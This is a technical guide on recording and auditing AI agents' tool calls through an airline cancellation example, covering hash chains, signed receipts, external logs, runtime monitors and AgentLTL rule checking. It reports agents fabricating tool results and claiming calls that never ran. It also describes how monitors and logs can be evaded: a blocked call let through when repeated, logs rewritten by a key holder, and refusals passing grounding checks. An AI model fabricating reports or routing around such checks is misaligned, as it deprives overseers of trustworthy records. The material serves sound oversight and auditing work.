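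## Recording tool calls, results and verifier verdicts

A monitor needs little more than the trace to block a bad call. Someone who reviews the RES123 cancellation six months later also needs to know which version of the 24-hour rule applied, which program checked it and whether an employee intervened. The harness has to save this information during the run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

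### What to record for each call

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Plan, step and schema version | Compare the call with what the model had committed to at that point |
| Parameters as emitted and as executed | See whether the harness changed the call |
| Raw result and tool status | Recompute later values and tell a failed call from a blocked one |
| Times and record number | Check rules about order, even if two clocks disagree |
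| Rule and verifier, with versions | Repeat the check |
| Verdict and evidence | Find the earlier results on which the verdict rests |
| Override | Find out who allowed an action despite a verdict, and why |

The status of a tool call needs two values, one for whether the tool ran and one for whether it succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a recorder that runs outside the agent's process and stores these as the flags `executed` and `ok`. If the monitor blocks `Cancel-Resv`, `executed` is false. If the airline's server receives the call and rejects it, `executed` is true and `ok` is false.

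The record below covers the `Cancel-Resv` call. It includes an extra rule, added to show an override, that the customer must confirm the cancellation. A language model judges from the conversation whether the customer has done so. The hashes are shortened and are explained below.

```json
{
  "run": "run-8841",
  "record": 4,
  "plan": { "id": "plan-2", "step": 4, "schema": "cancellation-plan 1.3" },
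  "call": {
    "id": "call-4",
    "tool": "Cancel-Resv 2.0",
    "emitted_parameters": ["reservation_id"],
    "executed_parameters": { "reservation_id": "RES123" },
    "started": "2026-10-05T14:03:22.410Z",
    "ended": "2026-10-05T14:03:23.052Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "executed": true,
    "ok": true,
    "raw": { "reservation_id": "RES123", "status": "cancelled" }
  },
  "checks": [
    { "rule": "flown-check 1.0", "verifier": "trace-monitor 3.2",
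      "verdict": "pass", "evidence": "record 2: No-Flown(RES123) = true" },
    { "rule": "24-hour-limit 2.1", "verifier": "trace-monitor 3.2",
      "verdict": "pass", "evidence": "record 3: Hours-Diff = 12" },
    { "rule": "customer-confirmed 1.0", "verifier": "judge-model 2026-08",
      "verdict": "unknown", "evidence": "message 6: 'ok, I guess'" },
    { "rule": "status-is-cancelled 1.0", "verifier": "trace-monitor 3.2",
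      "verdict": "pass", "evidence": "record 4: raw result" },
    { "rule": "database-matches 1.0", "verifier": "database-reader 1.1",
      "verdict": "not_run", "evidence": "none: reader offline" }
  ],
  "override": {
    "rule": "customer-confirmed 1.0", "by": "employee 4471",
    "at": "2026-10-05T14:02:57.000Z",
    "reason": "customer confirmed by phone", "approval": "approval-5531"
  },
  "previous_hash": "71c0...9a",
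  "hash": "e45b...03"
}
```

The model's plan contained only the reference `reservation_id`, which the harness replaced with RES123. Record 0 holds everything that stays the same throughout the run: the customer's request, the model and harness versions, the tool descriptions and the full text of the rules.

The harness should also append a short entry before it runs a tool. Otherwise, a crash just after the cancellation could leave the reservation cancelled with no trace of the agent's call in the log. If the offline database check runs later, its verdict should go in a new record, so that the original still shows the information the harness had at the time.

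### Why "unknown" and "not run" are not "pass"

A verdict of "unknown" means the verifier ran but could not decide, as when the judge could not tell whether "ok, I guess" was a confirmation. "Not run" means no check took place. Software can easily lose this distinction. If a verifier returns a list of violations, an empty list means it found none, but a badly written error handler may return the same empty list after a crash. The verdict field should therefore start as "not run" and change only when the verifier finishes.

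Suppose an auditor samples 100 cancellations, and the flown check passed in 60, failed in 5 and did not run in 35. If the harness had stored "not run" as "pass", the airline would report 95 percent compliance. True compliance in the sample could be anywhere from 60 percent, if every unchecked cancellation broke the rule, to 95 percent, if none did.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies similar reasoning to claims about many actions. In an invented teaching example, a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the complete log of the firm's authorization server contains no approval. That one violation is enough to refute the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the verdict is "undecidable", because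 someone may have given an approval that the surviving records don't show. Supporting the firm's claim would require evidence that the records cover every email.

A note in the agent's own interface that an employee approved the cancellation is weak evidence of an override, so the record for RES123 points to an approval in a separate system. That approval should name the employee and the exact reservation. The verdict stays "unknown" after the override, because the employee's approval didn't settle what the customer's message meant.

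### Typed verdicts from a model

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, present HEART, a system in which language models plan the work, fill in the parameters, operate the tools and verify the results. The verifier judges four criteria after each call. For the cancellation, its pass record would be:

```json
{
  "status": "PASS",
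  "step": 4,
  "criteria": {
    "task_completion": "pass",
    "argument_consistency": "pass",
    "execution_validity": "pass",
    "constraint_satisfaction": "pass"
  }
}
```

If any criterion fails, the whole verdict is a fail, and the verifier must list the failed criteria and diagnose the problem precisely. The planner uses this feedback to revise the plan. For example, if the agent had skipped the flown check, a useful fail record would mark `constraint_satisfaction` as failed and name the missing call.

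The fixed format lets software act on the verdict but does not make the verdict correct. According to its prompt, HEART's verifier receives the result, the plan step and the tool's schema. It must judge whether the arguments match the user's intent and whether the call respected business rules, but its inputs include neither the user's message nor the rules. The format has no "unknown" option, so the model has to choose pass or fail even without that information. A pass record also cites no evidence that a reviewer could check.

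In the default setup, the small model Qwen3-8B fills every role, so the verifier may repeat the planner's mistakes. The tool wrapper's prompt also has the model write out the tool's status and result, so the verifier may be judging an inaccurate copy. The harness should save the raw result before any model handles it.

Removing the verifier lowered HEART's pass rate on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to web services, from 75.1 to 47.6 percent. Jin and colleagues got the same rate when they disabled re-planning, so the benefit comes from retrying after a failure. These figures don't measure how often individual verdicts were right. Unlike Soteria's monitor, a model may also give different verdicts on the same inputs, so the harness should store the model's version, prompt and inputs with each verdict.

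### Signed receipts from the harness

If the model wrote the log, a fabricated tool call could come with a fabricated log entry. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, prevents this by having the harness sign a receipt for every call. The system, NabaOS, works as follows:

1. The harness runs the tool and computes a hash, a short code derived from the data, for the input and another for the output.
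2. It extracts facts from the output, such as the number of results or a price.
3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, and writes an answer that labels each claim with its source.
5. A program looks up the receipts and compares their contents with the claims.

With K as the secret key and H as the hash function, the signature is

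s = HMAC(K, identifier | tool | H(input) | H(output) | time)

HMAC is a standard method for computing a code that nobody can produce without the secret key. If the model's answer reports a refund and cites an invented receipt, the lookup finds nothing. If the receipt shows $240 but the answer states $310, the comparison fails.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained an inserted error.

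| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best competing method, a trained classifier, found 68 percent of the errors and flagged 10 percent of the clean responses.

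The results contain unexplained discrepancies. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the detection rates for the six error types average 87.2 percent, and the two figures should match because the types were equally common. A lookup should also catch every invented receipt, yet 5.8 percent of fabricated calls escaped detection. A script generated the errors, and real ones may be subtler.

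The receipt's design also has a flaw. Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula omits the count and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. The harness should sign every field that the verifier uses.

HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so an outside auditor who could check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* uses public-key signatures, which an auditor can check without being able to create them. Its software also provides no way to sign model-written text.

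### Linking records with hashes

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal that someone has deleted one. A hash chain does, by making each record's hash depend on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The first record needs a fixed starting value, and the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". The prototype also has a function that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

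Suppose `Hours-Diff` returned 26, and someone later changes the result in record 3 to 12. The stored h(3) no longer matches the record. If the person replaces h(3), h(4) no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h(3). But someone who can edit the whole log can recompute every hash from h(3) onward, and the chain will verify again.

The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, makes the latest hash available so that operators can copy it to external append-only storage. If the airline copies the hash every hour, it can detect any later change to records that existed at the last copy. Someone could still rewrite or delete the records added since then without being detected.

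A secret key also helps detect tampering by an attacker who doesn't have it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deleted, reordered and forged entries. The check detected all 500 attempts, as expected from its design. An operator who holds the key could still rewrite the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an operator controls entirely.

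No hash chain can detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of the programming agent aider. In 14 runs they made the harness omit one of the model's replies, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

### A second record outside the harness

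Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, an unmodified SWE-agent saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without logging it or the rejection, and the remaining record looked complete.

Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can't establish that every action complied. For example, an agent might make three permitted cancellations in one history, and the same three plus a forbidden one in another. If the harness omits the forbidden cancellation, the two logs are identical, so no check based only on the log can distinguish the histories. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the omitted action never enters them.

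Dai and colleagues therefore keep a second log outside the harness. It records every message between the harness and the model, along with the processes started and files changed. A program then compares the two logs. Anything found only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

With rules fixed before the runs, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless text. A language model that read the records without the outside log flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones.

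The outside log can also miss problems. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the log of messages recorded a pass. The process log exposed the change in all 11 such runs because it had recorded the test program's exit code. An airline may already have a suitable second record in its reservation database, if another team runs it. A cancellation that appears only in the database would point to a missing entry in the harness's log, while one that appears only in the harness's log would suggest that the cancellation never took effect.

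Dai and colleagues looked for an independently checkable record in sixteen agent frameworks and found none. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

### Replaying a run

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replaying a stored record from rerunning the agent. A replay reloads the saved data and repeats the checks without calling the model or any tool. In the paper's tests, a replay took 1.31 milliseconds, compared with 16.88 seconds for a rerun.

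A developer with the raw results and the exact version of the verifier can use a replay to confirm that `Hours-Diff` returned 12 and that 12 satisfies the recorded rule. Rerunning the agent on RES123 in the live system would be unsafe, and the reservation would already be cancelled. The developer would have to supply the recorded tool results in a test environment instead. The model might still generate different calls, but that would not make the original record wrong.

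Hu and colleagues also address cases where an auditor has a genuine claim, source and trace that don't belong together. Their receipts use a single hash over the exact words of the claim, the source passage, the source's version and the events that led to the answer. The hash detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When an attacker moved a claim from one run to another, it exposed 99.2 percent of the swaps, compared with 22.7 percent when the citation and trace were linked only by a shared run number.

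The method assumes an honest recorder, and an intact receipt does not mean that the source supports the claim. In a smaller experiment, the check rejected all 144 receipts with altered contents, but a simple word-overlap test accepted all 16 claims designed to resemble the source without following from it.

### Privacy, retention and redaction

A record detailed enough to replay may contain names, payment details and private conversations. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. To check the flown rule, for instance, an auditor needs the reservation number and the result, not the customer's reason for cancelling.

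Deleting an old record would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and computing the chain from their hashes and the decisions. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the row and adds an entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies, and the auditor can see that a check passed but can no longer repeat it. The airline should therefore set a retention period that outlasts any likely dispute.

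A plain hash can also reveal what it replaces. There are only 1,000 reservation numbers of the form RES plus three digits, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and erasing that value when it erases the contents.

### Tracing standards and legal duties

Two widely used specifications cover parts of the record. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, let a tool declare a schema for its output. If a tool declared one, the server had to return structured results that matched it. An error flag marked failed calls. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, had draft conventions in 2025 that gave each tool execution its own timed entry with the tool's name. Arguments and results were optional because they could contain sensitive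 data. Neither specification required the rule version or the override that the cancellation record contains. Both change often, so developers should check the current text.

Zhao found a similar gap in a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. For the airline, a log with only these fields would show that the agent called `Cancel-Resv` but not which reservation it cancelled.

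Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* states that the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, and to monitoring its operation. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

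These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. An amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards as one reason for the amendments. By September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

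An airline's cancellation agent probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, but one that helps decide whom to hire could fall within them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, for work that people and AI systems share, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. No court or regulator has to accept that reading. A company that wants to allow for it could record both an employee's approval of an override and the information the employee saw before giving it.

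## Auditing a finished run against its rules

An auditor examines the record of the RES123 cancellation after the run is over, and so can make checks that a runtime monitor cannot. By then the agent has met or broken every rule that required a later action, and the auditor can read its final message. The checks work best in a fixed order because each relies on those before it. For example, testing whether `No-Flown` came before `Cancel-Resv` proves little if the log is missing calls. Nor does it help much to match the final message to recorded results if those results concern the wrong reservation.

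### The order of the checks

The auditor first checks whether the record is complete. For RES123, the record numbers should have no gaps, every call should have a result, and the airline's database should show the same cancellation as the log. The auditor also needs to know how the run ended. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested programs that label agents' traces, using arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. One model, nemotron-3-ultra, left 10 of 30 problems unfinished, each time because it reached the step limit. Counting those runs as wrong answers would treat a limit in the harness as an arithmetic error. Likewise, a cancellation run that stops after the flown check has broken no rule about order, but the auditor should label it "cut off", not "pass".

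Next, the auditor reruns the tools that can safely run again. `Hours-Diff` needs only the booking time and the time of the original call. `No-Flown` would need a copy of the database from that day, and `Cancel-Resv` must not run again. If the replay returns 26 where the log has 12, either the tool or the log is faulty, and the auditor should find out which before judging the agent. Adeniji and colleagues replayed every recorded call in 10,881 traces and reproduced all the results, which confirmed that the calculator's faults were the ones they had planted.

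If the record is sound, the auditor can check the order and parameters of the calls against the airline's three rules. None of those rules covers the customer's request, so the auditor should also confirm that the agent cancelled the reservation the customer asked about.

The fourth step compares the airline's database before and after the run. RES123 should now have the status "cancelled" with one refund of $240, and nothing else should have changed. Many benchmarks check little more than this final state, so a run can break rules and still pass. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs by three models on airline and retail tasks and found violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. GPT-5 judged the violations, so the exact range is uncertain. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a run with a perfect score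 in which the agent skipped a mandatory calculation tool and wrote "$248 + $259 = $507" itself. The sum is right, but an agent that keeps skipping the tool would eventually make an error.

A state comparison can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) describes a benchmark run in which a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The evaluator's expected result was an unchanged database, so the run passed. An auditor therefore has to work out what the request called for, as well as confirm that nothing forbidden happened.

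The last step traces each claim in the final message to a tool result. "I have cancelled RES123 and refunded $240" contains two claims about actions and one amount, and each needs a matching call. Cao and colleagues also check statements about policy at this step. For example, the agent might tell the customer that the airline allows cancellation within 48 hours, which contradicts the policy but not any tool result.

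A correct value may also fail to match the trace. In the calculator experiment, a tool might return 29 when the true value was 30, and the model would continue with 30 without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. Each model silently corrected between 10 and 85 percent of the planted faults whose effect the researchers could determine. An auditor who checks only the answer would miss the faulty tool, but checking only for a match with the trace would count a correct answer as an error. The auditor should record the value as "correct but unsupported" and note that the tool needs inspection.

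Programs that label such behaviour need checking too. One label in the experiment, "verified", depended on the model repeating an identical call, and human reviewers agreed with it only weakly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each automatic label with its evidence, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction.

### Writing rules in AgentLTL

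An airline with thousands of cancellations needs a program for most of this work. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for rules about order and parameters, along with software that checks a trace against them. A trace again lists each call with its arguments and result, along with its position in the run. Built-in predicates test simple facts about the trace, such as whether a tool ran, how often, with which arguments and with what result. Temporal operators combine these facts. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so

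G(search → F cite)

requires the agent to cite something after every search. Quantifiers repeat a test for each value that a program extracts from the trace, such as every reservation the agent cancelled.

The flown rule shows why the quantifiers matter. The obvious way to write it is `Before(No-Flown, Cancel-Resv)`, but this predicate compares only the first call to each tool. If the agent checks RES118, cancels it, and then cancels RES123 without a check, the rule passes. The predicate is also false if either tool never ran, so it would fail an agent that correctly refused to cancel after 26 hours. A better version is

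∀x ∈ Cancelled. FlownCheckedBefore(x)

Here `Cancelled` lists the reservation numbers in the cancellation calls. `FlownCheckedBefore` is a short function the developer supplies, which looks for an earlier flown check on reservation x that returned true. If the agent cancelled nothing, the list is empty and the rule holds.

Elkoussy and Perez define the built-in predicates over the whole trace, not just the part after the current position. Taken literally, this means the search rule would hold even if the only citation came before the search. Their worked example suggests the more sensible reading, that the citation must come after the search, but a developer should still test every rule on a few traces with known verdicts, including one with the steps in the wrong order.

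The same rules can also check calls during a run, except for those that call for a later action, such as the search rule.

### The compliance score

AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and combines the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1:

C = 1 − (violated weight / total weight)

In the benchmark that accompanies the language, a program generates the rules for each task from one correct reference trace. The rules fall into six layers.

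| Layer | Weight per rule | Equivalent in the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | 2 | After 26 hours, the agent declines and does not cancel |
| Arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | `No-Flown` receives RES123 |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | The calls follow the reference order from lookup to refund |
| Order of pairs | 3 | `No-Flown` comes before `Cancel-Resv` |
| Number of calls | 3 | `Refund-Resv` runs exactly once |
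| Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 | `Refund-Resv` receives 240 |

Exact arguments have the lowest weight so that one early arithmetic mistake, which makes every later value wrong, doesn't give an otherwise orderly run a low score. That is reasonable for a benchmark of procedure, but an airline is unlikely to consider a wrong refund its least important error, so it has to choose its own weights.

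Suppose the airline gives the flown check a weight of 4, the 24-hour limit 3, the refund amount 2, and a rule against repeated lookups 1. The total is 10. A run that skips the flown check and follows the other rules scores

C = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6

A run that passes the flown check but cancels after 26 hours and looks up the reservation twice also scores 0.6. A run that refunds $310 instead of $240 scores 0.8, which looks good even though the error cost the airline $70.

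Averaging scores across runs loses even more information. If 5 of 100 runs skip the flown check and the rest are perfect, the average is 0.98. If 20 of 100 runs repeat a lookup and do nothing else wrong, the average is also 0.98. The airline can also raise the score by adding easy rules. With ten more rules of weight 1 that every run passes, a run that skips the flown check scores 0.8.

The airline should therefore report the results for each mandatory rule separately, as in "flown check: 95 passed, 5 failed", and fail any run that breaks one, whatever its score. AgentLTL's software already returns a verdict for each rule, so this takes no extra checking. The combined score is more useful for comparing versions of an agent and as a training reward, where partial credit helps.

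The score has no category for "unknown", so a rule passes or fails even when records are missing from the log. The flown rule fails if the record of `No-Flown` is missing, but passes if the record of `Cancel-Resv` is missing, because the list of cancelled reservations is then empty. Both verdicts could be wrong, which is another reason to check that the log is complete first.

### Seven models under three settings

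Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve types of task at five levels of difficulty, with reference traces of 2 to 50 calls. The tools performed fixed arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so the models couldn't rely on outside knowledge. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the software only scored the finished trace. Under "block-and-warn", when a call broke a rule, the software blocked it and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. "Soft-block" also blocked such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

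| Model | Order passed, baseline | Compliance: baseline | Warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
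| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |

Every model did worst on the order of the whole sequence. The models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but called the tools in the wrong order. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the rule requires the exact order of one reference trace, and models sometimes sent several calls together when the procedure listed them one by one. If the reference trace for RES123 ran `No-Flown` before `Hours-Diff`, a run that reversed them would fail, although the airline allows either order. An auditor should write only the ordering rules that the policy requires.

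Accuracy and compliance have to be measured separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94 percent of the tasks correctly but passed only 15 percent of the sequence checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance but answered only 43 percent correctly.

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It lowered the share of correct answers for five, though not the same five. The average share of correct answers still rose by about 2 points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez call soft-block the worst setting for four models, but in their tables it has the lowest compliance for three and the fewest correct answers for five. Ending a run early prevents the model from recovering and can stop a cancellation before the refund. Letting a repeated call through is no better for refunds, because a model could get a blocked refund through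 by repeating the call.

### Testing whether the trace supports the answer

AgentLTL can also express grounding. If a is the final answer, the rule is

∀e ∈ ent(a). e ∈ out(τ)

where ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer and out(τ) the set that the tools returned. To test it, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. The models could list folders and read files. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category when the prompt asked the models to consult the code.

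| Model | Correct, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

The two larger models were right about half the time, but the test found almost none of their answers grounded. The small model often named a file it had opened even though the function was somewhere else, which shows that a grounded value can still be wrong.

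Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the larger models answered from memory, but their evidence is weak. The test counts only files that the agent opened, so an agent that found the right path in a folder listing and cited it would fail, even though a tool had returned that path. Memory should also help most with popular projects, but according to the paper's appendix, correct but ungrounded answers made up 51.3 percent of the total for the least popular projects and 22.9 percent for the most popular ones. In the main text, Elkoussy and Perez report the trend in correct answers backwards and cite it as support for the memory explanation. Popular projects also tend to be larger and harder to search, so the experiment can't show whether the models answered from memory.

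The rule is flawed because any refusal passes it. A refusal names nothing, so nothing it names can be missing from the trace. When a stricter prompt told the models to use only what they had read and otherwise to reply that they didn't know, more answers passed the test, but refusals made up 91.7 percent of the passes for Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4 percent for Gemma-4-31B. Similarly, "Sorry, I can't help with that" would pass a grounding check on RES123 even if the customer was entitled to a refund. An auditor should count refusals separately and check whether a recorded result, such as 26 hours since booking, justified each one.

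### Gurram's structured validator

One program can carry out most of these steps. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a four-part validator that does this and used it to re-score 33,583 traces from 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools.

| Part | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent made every required call, in the required order |
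| Parameters | The values that the harness executed match the request |
| State | The successful changes are exactly the required ones |
| Answer | The message contains every required value, and each value in it comes from a correct result, the request or a simple calculation |

A run is correct only if it passes every part that applies. The validator, which doesn't use a language model, also records the first failed condition, so a reader can tell a wrong parameter from a missing call. For 12,673 traces, only the final answer and a count of steps remained, so Gurram could test only the last part and kept those scores separate.

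Gurram checked the simulated tools by replaying all 10,396 stored results that depended only on a call's inputs, and every one matched. Calendar results also depended on events created in other sessions, so for those the validator used the result the agent had received.

The benchmark's own answer key was less reliable. Each task came with a stored list of correct calls, but in 360 of the 945 tasks that a program could verify, the list contradicted the request. The task generator had often picked a detail, such as a product number, for the request and then picked it again at random for the list. Gurram therefore derived the required calls from the request. Scoring against the stored lists would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8 percent to 27.5 percent.

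The benchmark's reference texts were no better as a standard, because they described tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of answering them. The earlier scoring method accepted an answer if it shared the opening characters or an early word with the reference text. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 percent on 306 traces under this method, but 5.6 percent on the same traces under the validator. It had run no tool in 94 percent of them, but text matching could still accept an invented forecast because it contained the word "Mumbai". The two methods also ranked the models almost independently. The top model under the validator, o3-mini, was second from last under text matching, though it had only 35 traces.

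Three people labelled a sample of the traces. The validator could score 85 of these, and its verdict differed from the people's majority verdict on 18. A check against the replayed results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the people in none, with 2 unclear. The people agreed closely with one another but could still be wrong, because they had seen only the vague reference texts. However, only one person made the check, and Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data.

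### What one wrong argument does

Gurram used the validator to measure how far a single error spreads, comparing 1,085 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair used the same model and task, but in one of them the harness replaced an argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The model had already written the call, so it could detect the change only from the result.

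The error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent, an increase of 22.0 points before rounding (95 percent confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the rate rose by 44.7 points. Of the 286 runs that went from right to wrong, 157 ended without the agent making the call with the correct value. Comparing the executed arguments with the request can catch this error, which a schema can't.

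The choice of scoring method nearly hid the effect. On the same pairs, a panel of three model judges using the vague reference texts estimated an increase of 2.5 points, while text matching showed a decrease of 3.2 points.

Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini seemed almost immune because the harness had few tool calls to corrupt. Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely called a tool, and most of GPT-4o-mini's runs contained no call that executed. An agent can therefore score well on a robustness test by not using its tools, which an auditor can detect by also counting calls.

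### Reports of calls that never ran

Gurram also counted runs in which the agent reported a tool's result when no tool had returned anything. The rate ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

The harness caused much of this fabrication. Its prompt asked the model to write an action, wait for the result and then write a final answer, but nothing stopped the model after the action. If the model wrote the action and the final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. In this part of the study, this happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs that made no tool call. For the airline, the final message would read "your reservation is cancelled" even though the harness had discarded the cancellation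 request.

A developer can prevent this by stopping generation after each action, by rejecting a final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or by using the model's built-in function calling. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 percent with built-in function calling. The simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication. In a separate trial of 320 paired tasks, models fabricated results in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

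The rates come from older models in one flawed harness, and current agents may do much better. The harness left parameter schemas out of the prompt. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent.

### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

The study also tested a runtime monitor that took about 7 microseconds per trace. It withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5 percent of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent when answers were graded by text matching.

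Withholding answers at random would also have reduced that share, to 37.1 percent, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. On three open-weight models, the monitor chose no better than chance. With GPT-4o-mini under the validator, it did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and an unmonitored run had got 100 of those wrong. A random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong answers. Part of that gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

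The number check caused most of the false alarms because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported values. The monitor also missed all the altered arguments, since those calls ran without an error. It looked for general signs of trouble, whereas the monitor in Soteria tests specific rules. Earlier versions of Gurram's study claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. Gurram dropped that claim after comparing the monitor with random withholding.

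### Programs, judges and faulty references

Programs can check fewer tasks than model judges can. Gurram had to exclude 146 of 1,091 tasks, including general-knowledge questions and requests with dates such as "tomorrow". For the rest, the validator needed separate parsing code for 38 types of request, which a model judge doesn't need. In the airline example, a program can handle the flown check, the time limit and the refund amount, but a model judge or a person has to interpret the customer's "ok, I guess".

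Once written, a program takes almost no compute to run, whereas the judge that Elkoussy and Perez compared with their grounding rule needed five model calls per trace. The two methods agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, but mainly because both found most answers ungrounded. A judge's verdicts also vary with its instructions. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, Gurram found agreement with human labels between 0.21 and 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one judge-scored benchmark 23 times with the same agent, the score ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, partly because the agent behaved differently between runs and partly because the judge wrote new criteria for every run.

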